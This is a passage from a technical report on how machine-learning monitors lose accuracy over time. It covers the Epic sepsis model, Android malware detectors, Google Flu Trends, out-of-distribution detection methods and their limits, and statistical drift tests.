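Changes over time are harder to study, because Epic does not publish its model. *AI Gone Astray*, a 2022 supplement by Yang, Karstens and colleagues to a STAT News investigation, used approximations of it. They trained models with similar inputs on intensive care patients at a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. The AUC of a recurrent neural network fell from 0.73 to 0.53 by 2017–2019. Much of this loss came from the hospital's switch in October 2015 to a new edition of the standard diagnosis codes, which the network had not been trained on. The AUC of a version trained without diagnosis codes fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

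Epic's first model, however, was a logistic regression, and the AUC of the experiment's logistic regression fell by 0.08 both with and without the new codes, so the codes do not explain its decline. Staff had also started taking fewer samples for infection tests in the first ten hours of a stay. Because the formal definition of sepsis depends partly on when staff take samples, the average recorded onset moved from 9 hours to 12. Yang and colleagues stress that their results do not measure the commercial product, and that hospitals could have retrained their models.

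*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* shows how a similar decline in performance would affect patients. Among 100 people admitted to intensive care in 2017–2019, about 11 would have sepsis. A model trained on data from 2008–2010 would miss one more of these cases and raise seven more false alarms than its earlier performance implied. Staff could notice the extra false alarms, but would struggle to find the extra missed case without reviewing records.

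### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021 and released it in 2022, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022). The new version uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and each hospital system can train it on data from its own past patients.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems. The new model's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the test included only scores from before clinicians suspected sepsis, the new model's AUC was still 0.80 to 0.90. This suggests that the old definition and inputs had caused much of the trouble, though local training probably helped too.

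No single threshold suited all four systems. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37. At those settings, between 74% and 87% of alerts were false. The comparison also left out some patients who had no blood count within the first hour, which meant the new model could not give them a reliable early score. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

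Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system, so its scores could not influence treatment. The AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions they used. They found no decline from week to week, but the test lasted less than six months. In August 2025 Epic said 95 organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the old one.

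### Malware detectors tested on later years

Malware authors change their programs to avoid detection. Researchers can measure the effect by training a detector on old programs and testing it on newer ones, but many early studies didn't do this. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined why published Android malware detectors had F1 scores as high as 0.99. F1 is 2pr/(p + r), where p is precision and r is recall, and a perfect detector scores 1.

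Pendlebury and colleagues found two common mistakes in studies of malware detectors. Some studies mixed programs from different years, so they trained detectors on newer malware and tested them on older malware. Others used an unrealistic proportion of malware. They set rules to prevent both mistakes and retested three detectors on 129,000 apps spanning three years. An extended version of the work, *TESSERACT* (2024), adds that even repeatedly retrained detectors may not perform consistently over time.

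For *LAMDA*, a newer collection, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) gathered about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained four kinds of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014 and held out the last month of each year for a first test. The results for LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, were typical.

| Apps in the test | Malware missed | False positive rate | AUC |
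|---|---|---|---|
| Last months of 2013 and 2014 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 0.996 |
| 2016–2017 | 50.5% | 1.9% | 0.74 |
| 2018–2025 | 64.1% | 1.3% | 0.78 |

The detector missed far more malware while its false positive rate halved. Suppose an app store checks 100,000 new apps, of which 1,000 are malware. At first the detector would raise about 3,650 alarms, and 27% of them would be correct. With the rates for 2018–2025, it would raise about 1,650, and 22% would be correct. Staff would have fewer than half as many alarms to review and would find them nearly as reliable as before, but the detector would miss 641 malicious apps instead of 17.

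False positives do not always fall. When the same researchers repeated the experiment on API Graph, an older collection, LightGBM missed 22% of malware in the first test and 45% in the last, while its false positive rate rose from 0.3% to 0.6%. The losses in the main experiment also varied widely between years, and the share of malware missed in 2016–2017 had a standard deviation of 31 percentage points.

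Combining different kinds of information about an app helped detectors on newer apps but did not prevent their performance from declining. *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on 858,859 apps, using the contents of each app's files, its behaviour in a test environment, and the structure of its code. With file contents alone, LightGBM's F1 fell from 0.92 on apps from the training period to 0.40 on somewhat later ones and 0.36 on the latest. With behaviour alone, it fell from 0.85 to 0.35 and then 0.25. The best combination reached 0.48 on the latest apps.

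These figures come from experiments. Security companies retrain their detectors regularly, and none would leave one unchanged for eleven years. However, both collections exclude the most doubtful apps. The researchers labelled apps using VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs. They counted an app as malware if at least four programs flagged it and as harmless if none did, and they discarded apps flagged by one to three. The test could therefore leave out new malware that few antivirus programs recognise.

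### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google launched a website that estimated how much flu was circulating from people's searches. The CDC already collected reports from doctors on how many of their patients had flu-like illness, but took a week or two to publish them. Google's researchers compared 50 million common queries with the CDC's figures from past years to find those that had risen and fallen with them, and based their model on the 45 that matched best.

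The model's first big test came within months, when a new strain of H1N1 flu reached the United States in spring 2009. Seasonal flu is normally in decline then, and the model's estimates stayed well below the CDC's figures. Cook, Conrad and colleagues compared the two in a 2011 paper and found that people had searched differently during the pandemic. The model had learned from ordinary winters, so some of its queries may have tracked the season as much as the disease, a learned shortcut like those that misled the image detectors. Google introduced a revised model in September 2009.

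The revised model later failed in the opposite direction. At the height of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that flu-like illness accounted for more than twice the share of doctor visits that the CDC reported. *Nature* reported the gap in February 2013. A year later, Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues showed in *The Parable of Google Flu* that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks since August 2011. They suspected that Google's changes to its search engine were partly responsible, because suggested searches could increase flu queries without any increase in flu. Heavy news coverage may have done the same.

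Anyone could have found these errors within weeks by comparing Google's estimates with the CDC's reports, both of which were public. Lazer and colleagues showed that a simple forecast from two-week-old CDC reports would have been more accurate than Google's estimates. Google stopped publishing new estimates in 2015.

### How often models get worse with age

The cases above are well known because something went wrong, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Vela, Sharp and colleagues tried to measure that in *Temporal Quality Degradation in AI Models* (2022). They trained four standard types of model on each of 32 datasets from hospital operations, transport, finance and weather. Each model was trained on a period of past data, then tested on later dates without retraining. Of the 128 combinations of model and dataset, 91% got worse with time. Some declined gradually, while others worked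 well for a long period and then failed abruptly. Different types of model could also degrade differently on the same data.

The 91% figure counts every combination in which performance declined, whether or not the decline would have mattered to a user. The 128 combinations are not independent, since each dataset appears four times, and the 32 datasets were not chosen to represent models in general use. Vela and colleagues also studied models that predict quantities, not models that raise alarms. Their results make it reasonable to expect that an unattended monitor will get worse, but not to predict how fast, or whether its errors will be false alarms or misses.

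### How people found the failures

Michigan's nurses complained about the extra alerts within a month. Google's overestimates lasted much longer, probably because an inflated number on a website creates no work for anyone.

People discovered the misses only when they could check the detectors against a separate record of the truth. For sepsis, this was a review of patient records under a fixed definition, for malware the later verdicts of other antivirus programs, and for flu the reports from doctors. Only the doctors' reports were routinely available, and Google revised its flu model within months of the 2009 outbreak. The sepsis review required a research project that took years.

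The records used to check a monitor can have the same gaps as the monitor. The CDC's reports leave out people with flu who never see a doctor. The Sepsis-3 definition requires that clinicians order both a culture and antibiotics. If the model and the clinicians both overlook a patient with sepsis, that patient counts as someone who never had it.

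## Can a detector recognise inputs unlike its training data?

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score, separate from the monitor's alarm score, that estimates how closely the input resembles the training data. Operators set a threshold on this score too, and can send a person any input the detector rates as too unfamiliar, whatever its alarm score. These detectors are good at recognising inputs that are very different from the training data, such as handwritten digits sent to a model trained on photographs of animals and vehicles. They often miss unfamiliar inputs that resemble the training data, and no method can learn to recognise every possible kind of unfamiliar input.

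The second score is most useful when an attack gets a normal alarm score because the model's training data contained nothing like it. Because the second score is calculated for one input at a time, it cannot show that the mix of familiar inputs has changed. Detecting that change takes a statistical test on a whole batch of inputs.

### Scores from a classifier's output

The simplest detectors reuse a classifier that somebody has already trained. Suppose a network operator has one that sorts traffic into web browsing, email and file transfers. For each input, it computes a number f_k for each class k, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

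p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_c exp(f_c)

The largest of these is the maximum softmax probability, which Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed in 2016 as a simple measure of familiarity. If it is low, the classifier is unsure of the class and the detector flags the input. The energy score, from 2020, uses the overall size of the logits:

E = T log Σ_c exp(f_c / T)

T is a constant, set to 1 here. A low E marks an input as unfamiliar. The two scores can disagree, as they do for these illustrative logits.

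| Input | Logits (web, email, transfer) | Maximum softmax probability | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web page (familiar) | 6, 1, 0 | 0.99 | 6.0 |
| Web-based email (familiar) | 5, 4.8, 0 | 0.55 | 5.6 |
| New video protocol (unfamiliar) | 3, −2, −3 | 0.99 | 3.0 |
| New attack (unfamiliar) | 7, 0, 0 | 1.00 | 7.0 |

A detector that flags any input whose highest softmax probability is below 0.9 would flag only the web-based email, which is familiar but fits two classes. It would accept the video protocol, whose logits are each 3 lower than the ordinary web page's, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. An energy threshold of 5 would correctly accept the email and flag the video protocol. Neither score would catch the new attack, which has strong features of web browsing.

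### Distances in feature space

Other detectors use the values in the network's last hidden layer, known as its features. The Mahalanobis method describes each training class by the mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c of its features. If e(x) is the list of features of input x, the method computes

D² = min_c (e(x) − μ_c) Σ_c⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

and flags the input if D² is large. The covariance adjusts for how much each feature normally varies. For example, suppose one class has its mean at (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 2 in the first feature and 0.5 in the second, and the two features are uncorrelated. An input at (3, 0) has D² = (3/2)² = 2.25, while an input at (0, 2) has D² = (2/0.5)² = 16. The second input is closer to the mean in ordinary distance but much more unusual for this class.

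This method treats each class as a single oval cloud. If file transfers formed two separate clusters, at (−3, 0) and (3, 0), their mean would be at (0, 0), in the empty space between them, and an input there would have a distance of 0. The nearest-neighbour method avoids this problem by measuring the distance from the input to its k-th closest training example, where the builder chooses k. The closest examples to (0, 0) would be about 3 away, so the method could flag the input. However, the operator has to store the features of the training examples and search them for every new input.

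### How researchers measure success

Researchers usually report the AUC for separating familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95). To find FPR95, they set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar inputs, then measure the share of unfamiliar inputs that it also accepts. Because "positive" means familiar in this literature, a false positive is an unfamiliar input that the detector missed, not a false alarm, and "miss rate" would be a clearer name for the measure.

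A detector can have a high AUC and still miss many unfamiliar inputs. Suppose a detector's distance scores follow N(0,1) for familiar inputs and N(2,1) for unfamiliar ones. Its AUC is 0.92, but at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs, it misses 36% of unfamiliar ones.

At that threshold, the detector would also give investigators about 500 more items to check each day, because it flags 5% of familiar inputs and the network monitor from earlier sections scores 10,000 items a day. Cutting this to about 100 would raise the miss rate to 63%.

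### Confidence and distance measure something else

A classifier learns only what it needs to tell its training classes apart. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this makes it fundamentally unsuited to recognising inputs from outside those classes. Low confidence shows that an input is hard to assign to one known class, and a large distance from the training data shows that its features are unusual. But an input from a new source may have neither property, and a familiar input may have both.

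In one experiment, a small network learned to classify photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy and was then given photographs of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost completely with those for cats, because its training had not required it to separate them. The Mahalanobis distance distinguished dogs from the familiar classes with an AUC of only 0.54. Another network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks with about the same confidence as it classified real trucks.

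The problem also affects larger models. Li and colleagues studied four networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which gave it information no real detector would have. Even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two on difficult collections, which suggests that the features lacked some of the necessary information. The oracle is an imperfect limit, however, because a curved boundary might separate some of the images that its straight one could not.

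Much of the useful information in the features was hard to find. When the researchers kept only the directions in feature space that best distinguished a given unfamiliar collection, the AUC of the Mahalanobis method rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for one collection made the method worse on others, so an operator without examples of future inputs cannot tell which directions to keep.

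Confidence scores can be low even for familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so a classifier is reasonably unsure which one to name. When Li and colleagues used confidence scores to distinguish these images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from outside the 1,000 training classes, the AUCs were only about 0.6. On images of striped textures, every confidence score they tried was close to chance. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar collections, the maximum softmax probability had an average miss rate of 66.5%, and the energy score and two similar measures also averaged over 60%.

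Miss rates were even higher on text. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted as familiar about 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a collection based on image captions, and between 83% and 88% of pairs from another collection, QNLI. The SNLI result is less worrying than it looks, because SNLI poses the same task as the training data and the model may still have answered correctly. A model does not necessarily get unfamiliar inputs wrong, and estimating its error rate on them requires labels or further assumptions.

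A monitor can misjudge an unfamiliar input and also fail to recognise it as unfamiliar. The fake-image detector that Ojha and colleagues examined probably extracted similar features from diffusion images and real photographs. If so, a second score computed from those features would have accepted the same images that the first score missed.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 tests on seven datasets of documents, text and images. A linear classifier given labelled unfamiliar examples separated them from familiar ones with AUCs from 0.87 to 1.00, but no detector without such examples matched it. In the hardest case, posts from an internet discussion group about Mac hardware, the linear classifier had an AUC of 0.88, while the detectors scored between 0.51 and 0.60.

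### Larger models, more data and example outliers

Detection improves with larger models. A detector using the maximum softmax probability missed 83% of the images in ImageNet-OOD with Li and colleagues' smallest ImageNet network and 56% with the largest, a version of DINOv2 trained on data from across the internet. Even with the largest model, the linear oracle's AUC was more than 5 points below perfect, and the best practical detector did considerably worse than the oracle.

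Part of the improvement may come from training that makes fewer inputs unfamiliar. Some models did much better on ImageNet-OOD than their accuracy on ImageNet would predict. Their early training had used ImageNet-21K, the larger collection that ImageNet-OOD draws its images from. Such training is useful if the builders can guess what inputs will arrive, but the resulting score is little evidence of how the detector would respond to something truly new.

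More training data can make some detectors worse. The Bayesian methods that reduce overconfidence in ReLU networks rely on uncertainty about the model's weights, which shrinks as the training set grows, even if unfamiliar inputs remain. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian classifier on images of airplanes, dogs and trucks and found that it became worse at detecting unfamiliar images as they added training data.

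Another approach, outlier exposure, adds examples of unfamiliar inputs to the training set. The network minimises

L = average of ℓ(f(x), y) over familiar inputs + α × average of ℓ(f(x′), u) over outliers

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y is the correct class, and u gives every class the same probability. The second term trains the network to be unsure about the outliers, and α determines how much weight it has. When Li and colleagues tried this on a network trained on small photographs, it got better at detecting most collections of new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look quite different from the photographs that served as outliers.

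The method also lowered the network's accuracy by more than 10% on familiar kinds of object that were photographed or processed differently. A monitor using it might therefore give better warnings about strange inputs but perform worse when conditions change in ordinary ways.

Adding a class for "anything else" had similar limits. The researchers trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines. Training on outliers is not always necessary. *RankOOD* (2025) proposes a method that uses none, and in the paper's own tests it did better than every outlier-exposure method on images very different from the training data, for two of three training collections.

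### Density models can prefer foreign images

Density models estimate p(x), the probability density of the training data at an input x, without using classes. A detector can then flag any input where the density is low. Christopher Bishop suggested this in 1994, and many researchers considered it a sound way to detect unfamiliar inputs.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, showed that a detector can fail badly at recognising inputs unlike its training data. They trained a density model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured density in bits per dimension, where fewer bits mean a higher density.

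| Images | Trained on CIFAR-10 photographs | Trained on pictures of clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 3.39 | 2.90 |
| New images of the same kind | 3.46 | 2.96 |
| Foreign images | 2.39 (house numbers) | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

The model gave images of house numbers a higher density than its own training images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a difference of 1.07 bits per dimension comes to about 3,300 bits per image. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical new CIFAR-10 photograph. A detector that flagged low-density images would have flagged the CIFAR-10 photographs before the house numbers.

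Two other kinds of density model had the same problem. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 images. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute this difference partly to the variance of the data. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) describes the effect as strongest when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones, such as when a model trained on photographs of animals is tested on house numbers.

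One explanation is that the densest point in a distribution may be unlike anything that occurs in practice. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but real sequences nearly always have about 60 heads. A very plain image may similarly have a high density but almost never occur. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath rejected this explanation in 2021 and argued that small errors in the estimated density are enough to cause the failure.

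Le Lan and Dinh (2020) point out in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a perfectly estimated density depends on how someone chooses to represent the data. Suppose file transfers range from 1 to 1,000 megabytes and are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. The density per megabyte is 100 times higher at 1 megabyte than at 100, but the density on the logarithmic scale is the same at both sizes. A rule that flags low-density inputs would therefore treat the same large transfers as suspicious only if density were measured per megabyte.

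*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) argues that a detector should score an input by the ratio of its likelihood under the familiar distribution to its likelihood under an unfamiliar one. An operator then needs a second dataset to represent the unfamiliar inputs, and the quality of the score depends on how well that dataset is chosen.

Li and colleagues use a simple example to show that the best density model of familiar data is not always the best detector of unfamiliar inputs. Familiar inputs follow N(0,1), unfamiliar ones follow N(2,1), and the density model is N(μ,1). Setting μ to 0 matches the familiar data perfectly and gives an AUC of about 0.86, because the model assigns the same density to inputs at −2 and 2. Moving μ far to the left makes the model fit the familiar data very badly but raises the AUC to 0.92, because the density now falls steadily from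 left to right across the data.

The researchers saw the same conflict in real networks. The Mahalanobis method uses a simple density model of a network's features, and its detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved as they made that model fit the familiar images less well. *OOD Detection with immature Models* likewise reports that partly trained models mostly did better than fully trained ones, but its detectors used a score computed from the model's separate layers. Using the plain density, Nalisnick and colleagues found that Glow assigned higher density to house numbers than to familiar images throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped.

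### When unfamiliar inputs look like familiar ones

Some limits apply to every possible detection method. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) consider an algorithm that receives only familiar examples and must produce a rule for accepting or flagging new inputs. They call detection learnable if, as the number of examples grows, the algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error that any available rule could achieve. This must hold for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions under consideration, because the algorithm does not know which pair it will face.

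No detector can be perfect if the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap. Suppose familiar inputs are numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 and unfamiliar ones are spread evenly from 0.8 to 1.8. An input of 0.9 could come from either. A detector that accepts everything up to 1 misses 20% of unfamiliar inputs, and one that flags everything above 0.8 wrongly flags 20% of familiar ones.

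When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, an algorithm trained only on familiar examples cannot learn the best compromise. Accepting inputs in the overlap causes fewer errors if fewer than half of all inputs are unfamiliar, and flagging them causes fewer errors if more than half are. The familiar examples are identical in both cases, so they cannot show which choice is better. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable when there is overlap, provided the available rules include one that makes no errors on familiar inputs, such as "accept everything", and one that makes none on unfamiliar inputs, such as "flag everything".

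Overlap is a practical problem in security. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and copies its owner's habits may produce exactly the same data as the owner. In that case, more examples of the owner's behaviour would not help a detector tell the two apart.

Detection can be unlearnable even when the two distributions do not overlap. Fang and colleagues show that, for the usual kinds of neural network, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are more than 10⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so the result offers little practical reassurance.

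### Assumptions that make detection possible

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examine what further assumptions OOD detection would require, and distinguish two standards of learnability. Under uniform learnability, it is possible to say in advance how many examples will be enough for a given accuracy. Under non-uniform learnability, that number can depend on the data, and the algorithm may keep collecting examples until it has enough.

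Detection can fail even the weaker standard if the only assumption is that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. For instance, familiar inputs might take a huge number of separate values between 0 and 1, while the unfamiliar input is always one particular value in between. However many examples the algorithm collects, there could be so many familiar values that nearly every new one also falls between the examples. A rule that flags values between the examples would then flag nearly every new familiar input, while a rule that accepts them would accept the unfamiliar value too. A similar construction disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection would be learnable without overlap if the available rules were simple enough for ordinary supervised learning.

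Stronger assumptions help to different degrees.

| What one assumes | Learnable with enough examples? | Can anyone say in advance how many? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| A gap of at least a known size τ | Yes | Only if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
| No overlap, and the density of either group changes smoothly | Yes | Only if familiar inputs lie in a region of limited size |
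| No overlap, and familiar inputs fill a convex region | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
| The same, with no probability concentrated on the region's edge | Yes | No |

The gap is the easiest case to understand. Every unfamiliar input is more than τ away from every familiar one, so anything within τ of a training example must be familiar. The algorithm can draw a ball of radius τ around each example, accept whatever falls inside a ball and flag the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and it makes fewer false alarms as it collects more examples, because the balls cover more of the familiar region. This is close to how a nearest-neighbour detector works.

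The detector may need very many examples. If familiar inputs filled a cube with sides of length 10τ, covering it would take at least 32 balls of radius τ in two dimensions and almost 4 billion in ten. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space, so the number needed could be much lower.

Smoothness can partly replace the gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If the density of inputs is zero at the border and changes slowly, it stays low nearby, so few inputs fall where the detector might confuse the two groups. If the familiar region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the algorithm can accept anything that lies between its examples. This fails if most familiar inputs lie exactly on a curved edge, such as a circle, because the lines between a finite number of examples miss nearly all of that edge.

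The algorithms need the size of the gap or the degree of smoothness beforehand. Familiar examples alone are not enough to determine either, and an attacker may deliberately close the gap. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in published tests because the test data happen to have convenient properties.

### Where the methods work

Published tests usually divide unfamiliar data into "far" and "near". In OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, the far collections for a model trained on CIFAR-10 include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, and the near ones contain other everyday objects and animals. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tested a detector based on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and got very different results on the two groups.

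| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.00 | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 (near) | 0.92 | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten digits (far) | 1.00 | 0.01% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 (near) | 0.84 | 60% |
| ImageNet | Textures (far) | 0.97 | 18% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, a set of difficult photographs (near) | 0.84 | 61% |

These are the developers' own results. CLIP's huge training set probably included digits and textures, so the images may be unfamiliar only in that they fall outside the listed classes. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) explains that ImageNet's "near" and "far" groups are split by how hard the images are to detect, because ImageNet's classes are too varied to divide by meaning. Detectors' worse results on the near group are therefore expected.

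If the network monitor had a detector that performed as well on a new kind of attack as this one did on NINCO, it would flag about four of the day's ten attacks, along with about 500 harmless items. If the new attacks were as distinctive as handwritten digits among photographs, it would flag all ten, but investigators would still have to find them among the same 500 harmless items.

Detectors can also do fairly well when unfamiliar inputs resemble the training data. Balachandran repeatedly trained a document classifier with one type of document left out, then tested whether three detectors could recognise that type as unfamiliar. The AUCs ranged from 0.82 to 0.94 across memos, résumés, forms and scientific papers. An earlier version of the test had mistakenly left memos in the training data. One detector correctly accepted them as familiar, so it scored only 0.33, far worse than guessing.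 With the memos removed, it scored 0.91.

The best detection method depends on how much the unfamiliar inputs differ from the training data. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), a distance-based method called Residual was good at detecting images very different from plankton but weak on images close to the known types. The energy score and two of its variants did better on the close images but were less reliable on the distant ones. A marine laboratory worried about bubbles and stray particles might therefore choose Residual, but that could leave it likely to miss a new kind of plankton.

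## Can statistical tests on incoming data show that conditions have changed?

Statistical tests can show that conditions have changed when the change affects a large share of incoming items, or when operators can wait to collect many items. These drift tests compare recent data with reference data, and most don't need correct labels. They are poor at detecting a change confined to rare items, such as a new kind of attack among thousands of harmless connections. A positive result also doesn't show whether the monitor has become worse.

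### Comparing one number at a time

A two-sample test starts from the hypothesis that the reference and recent data come from the same distribution. It measures how much the samples differ and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the hypothesis is true. Operators typically treat a p-value below 5% as a drift alarm for the batch as a whole, not for any single item.

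The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares samples of a single number, such as the size of a file transfer. Let F(z) be the share of a sample at or below the value z. The test finds the value of z at which the two shares differ most:

Z = max over z of |F_reference(z) − F_recent(z)|

If 60% of last month's transfers were under 1 megabyte but only 45% of this month's are, then Z is at least 0.15. For two samples of n items each, the difference is significant at the 5% level when Z exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). With 10,000 items in each sample, this threshold is about 0.019.

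In the running example, a rare change barely moves this statistic. Suppose the operator of the network monitor applies the KS test to each day's 10,000 alarm scores. When the attackers change their method, 10 of those scores come from a new distribution, and Z rises by at most 0.0007. The operator would need about 8 million items in each sample, or 800 days of traffic, for a gap of that size to reach the 5% cutoff.

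However, if a software update raised every harmless score by 1, Z would be 0.38 and a few dozen items would be enough to detect the change. Even a rise of 0.05 would often trigger the test on a full day's data, although it would add only about 14 false alarms a day. The test is therefore far more sensitive to small changes in harmless traffic than to the loss of most of the monitor's recall.

### Testing many features

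Most items have many features, and an operator could run a KS test on each feature every day. With 100 features and a 5% significance level, about five tests a day would give a drift alarm even if nothing had changed. If the features were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 100 features, a feature raises an alarm only if its p-value is below 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The chance of any false drift alarm on a given day is then at most 5%, whether or not the features are independent. Daily testing could still produce one about every 20 days. With the stricter cutoff, a KS test also needs more than twice as much data to detect the same change in a feature.

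Testing each feature separately can miss a change in how features combine. Suppose large transfers and night-time logins each make up 10% of traffic and rarely occur together. If they start to coincide but each stays at 10%, the separate tests will find no change.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares all the features at once. It uses a kernel, a function that gives two items a similarity between 0 and 1. A common choice is κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖²/σ), where ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the items and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The squared discrepancy is

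MMD² = average κ within the reference data + average κ within the recent data − 2 × average κ between the two

If both samples come from the same distribution, items are on average as similar across the samples as within them, so MMD² is close to 0. If the average similarity is 0.5 within each sample but 0.4 between them, MMD² is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2.

A permutation test checks whether 0.2 is large by repeatedly mixing the items together, splitting them at random into two new groups and recalculating MMD². The p-value is the share of splits that give a result at least as large as the real one. The drawback is that the test compares every pair of items, so the computation grows with the square of the sample size.

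### Tests on the model's outputs

Images have too many pixels to test each one separately, so researchers usually reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. One method uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. Black-box shift detection, which Zachary Lipton and two colleagues proposed in 2018, uses the outputs of the classifier already in service. It compares the classifier's predictions on recent data with those on reference data, without needing correct labels for the recent data.

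The method has a mathematical justification under label shift. For a monitor with two outcomes, the share of items that raise an alarm is

a = br + (1 − b)f

where b is the base rate, r is recall and f is the false positive rate. Label shift leaves r and f unchanged. If they differ from each other, a changes whenever b does, so a change in predictions reveals a change in the base rate. With more classes, the equivalent condition is that the classifier's confusion matrix, the table of how often it assigns each true class to each prediction, has an inverse.

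The same equation can mislead an operator when recall changes instead. In the network example, the loss of recall lowers a from 1.074% to 1.008%. An operator who assumed label shift and kept r at 75% would solve for b and conclude that attacks had fallen from ten a day to about one.

Another option is to train a second classifier to tell recent items from reference items. If it does better than guessing on items held back from its training, the two samples differ. On 1,000 held-back items, half from each sample, about 526 correct answers would be enough to show a difference at the 5% level.

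Rabanser and colleagues point out that any method that reduces data to a shorter description can give different inputs the same description, so it is easy to construct a shift that the test will miss. They think such shifts are very unlikely to arise by accident, but they do not offer their methods as a defence against an adversary. This limitation matters for fraud and intrusion monitors, because attackers who imitate harmless items are trying to produce this kind of shift.

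### How much data the tests needed in early experiments

The experiments in *Failing Loudly* (2019) became a common starting point for later work. Rabanser and colleagues made ten kinds of changes to two collections of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of everyday objects and animals. They added noise, rotated or enlarged images, removed examples of one class, and made changes designed to fool the classifier. They then recorded how often each test detected the change at the 5% significance level when given between 10 and 10,000 altered images.

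Separate KS tests on the classifier's output probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction, did best overall.

| Images in the new sample | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All changes | 47% | 65% | 70% | 79% |
| Small changes | 14% | 36% | 40% | 54% |
| Large changes | 82% | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| Changes affecting 10% of the data | 25% | 44% | 54% | 66% |

The researchers were surprised that separate tests performed about as well as MMD despite the heavy correction. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones did much worse with small samples, at 21% for 100 images, but reached 67% with 10,000. The averages depend on the alterations the researchers chose, so they don't estimate how often a drift test would succeed in practice.

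Even the hardest of these conditions is easier than the network example, where a new attack method affects 0.1% of the data. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that when only 10% of items are unusual, methods that examine items individually may work better.

The tests also detected a shift that nobody had introduced. The standard training and test sets of handwritten digits are supposed to be random samples from the same source, but the sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. The difference was highly statistically significant, with a p-value of about 3 in 10 billion, but it did no apparent harm to the classifier.

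### Chest X-rays when COVID-19 arrived

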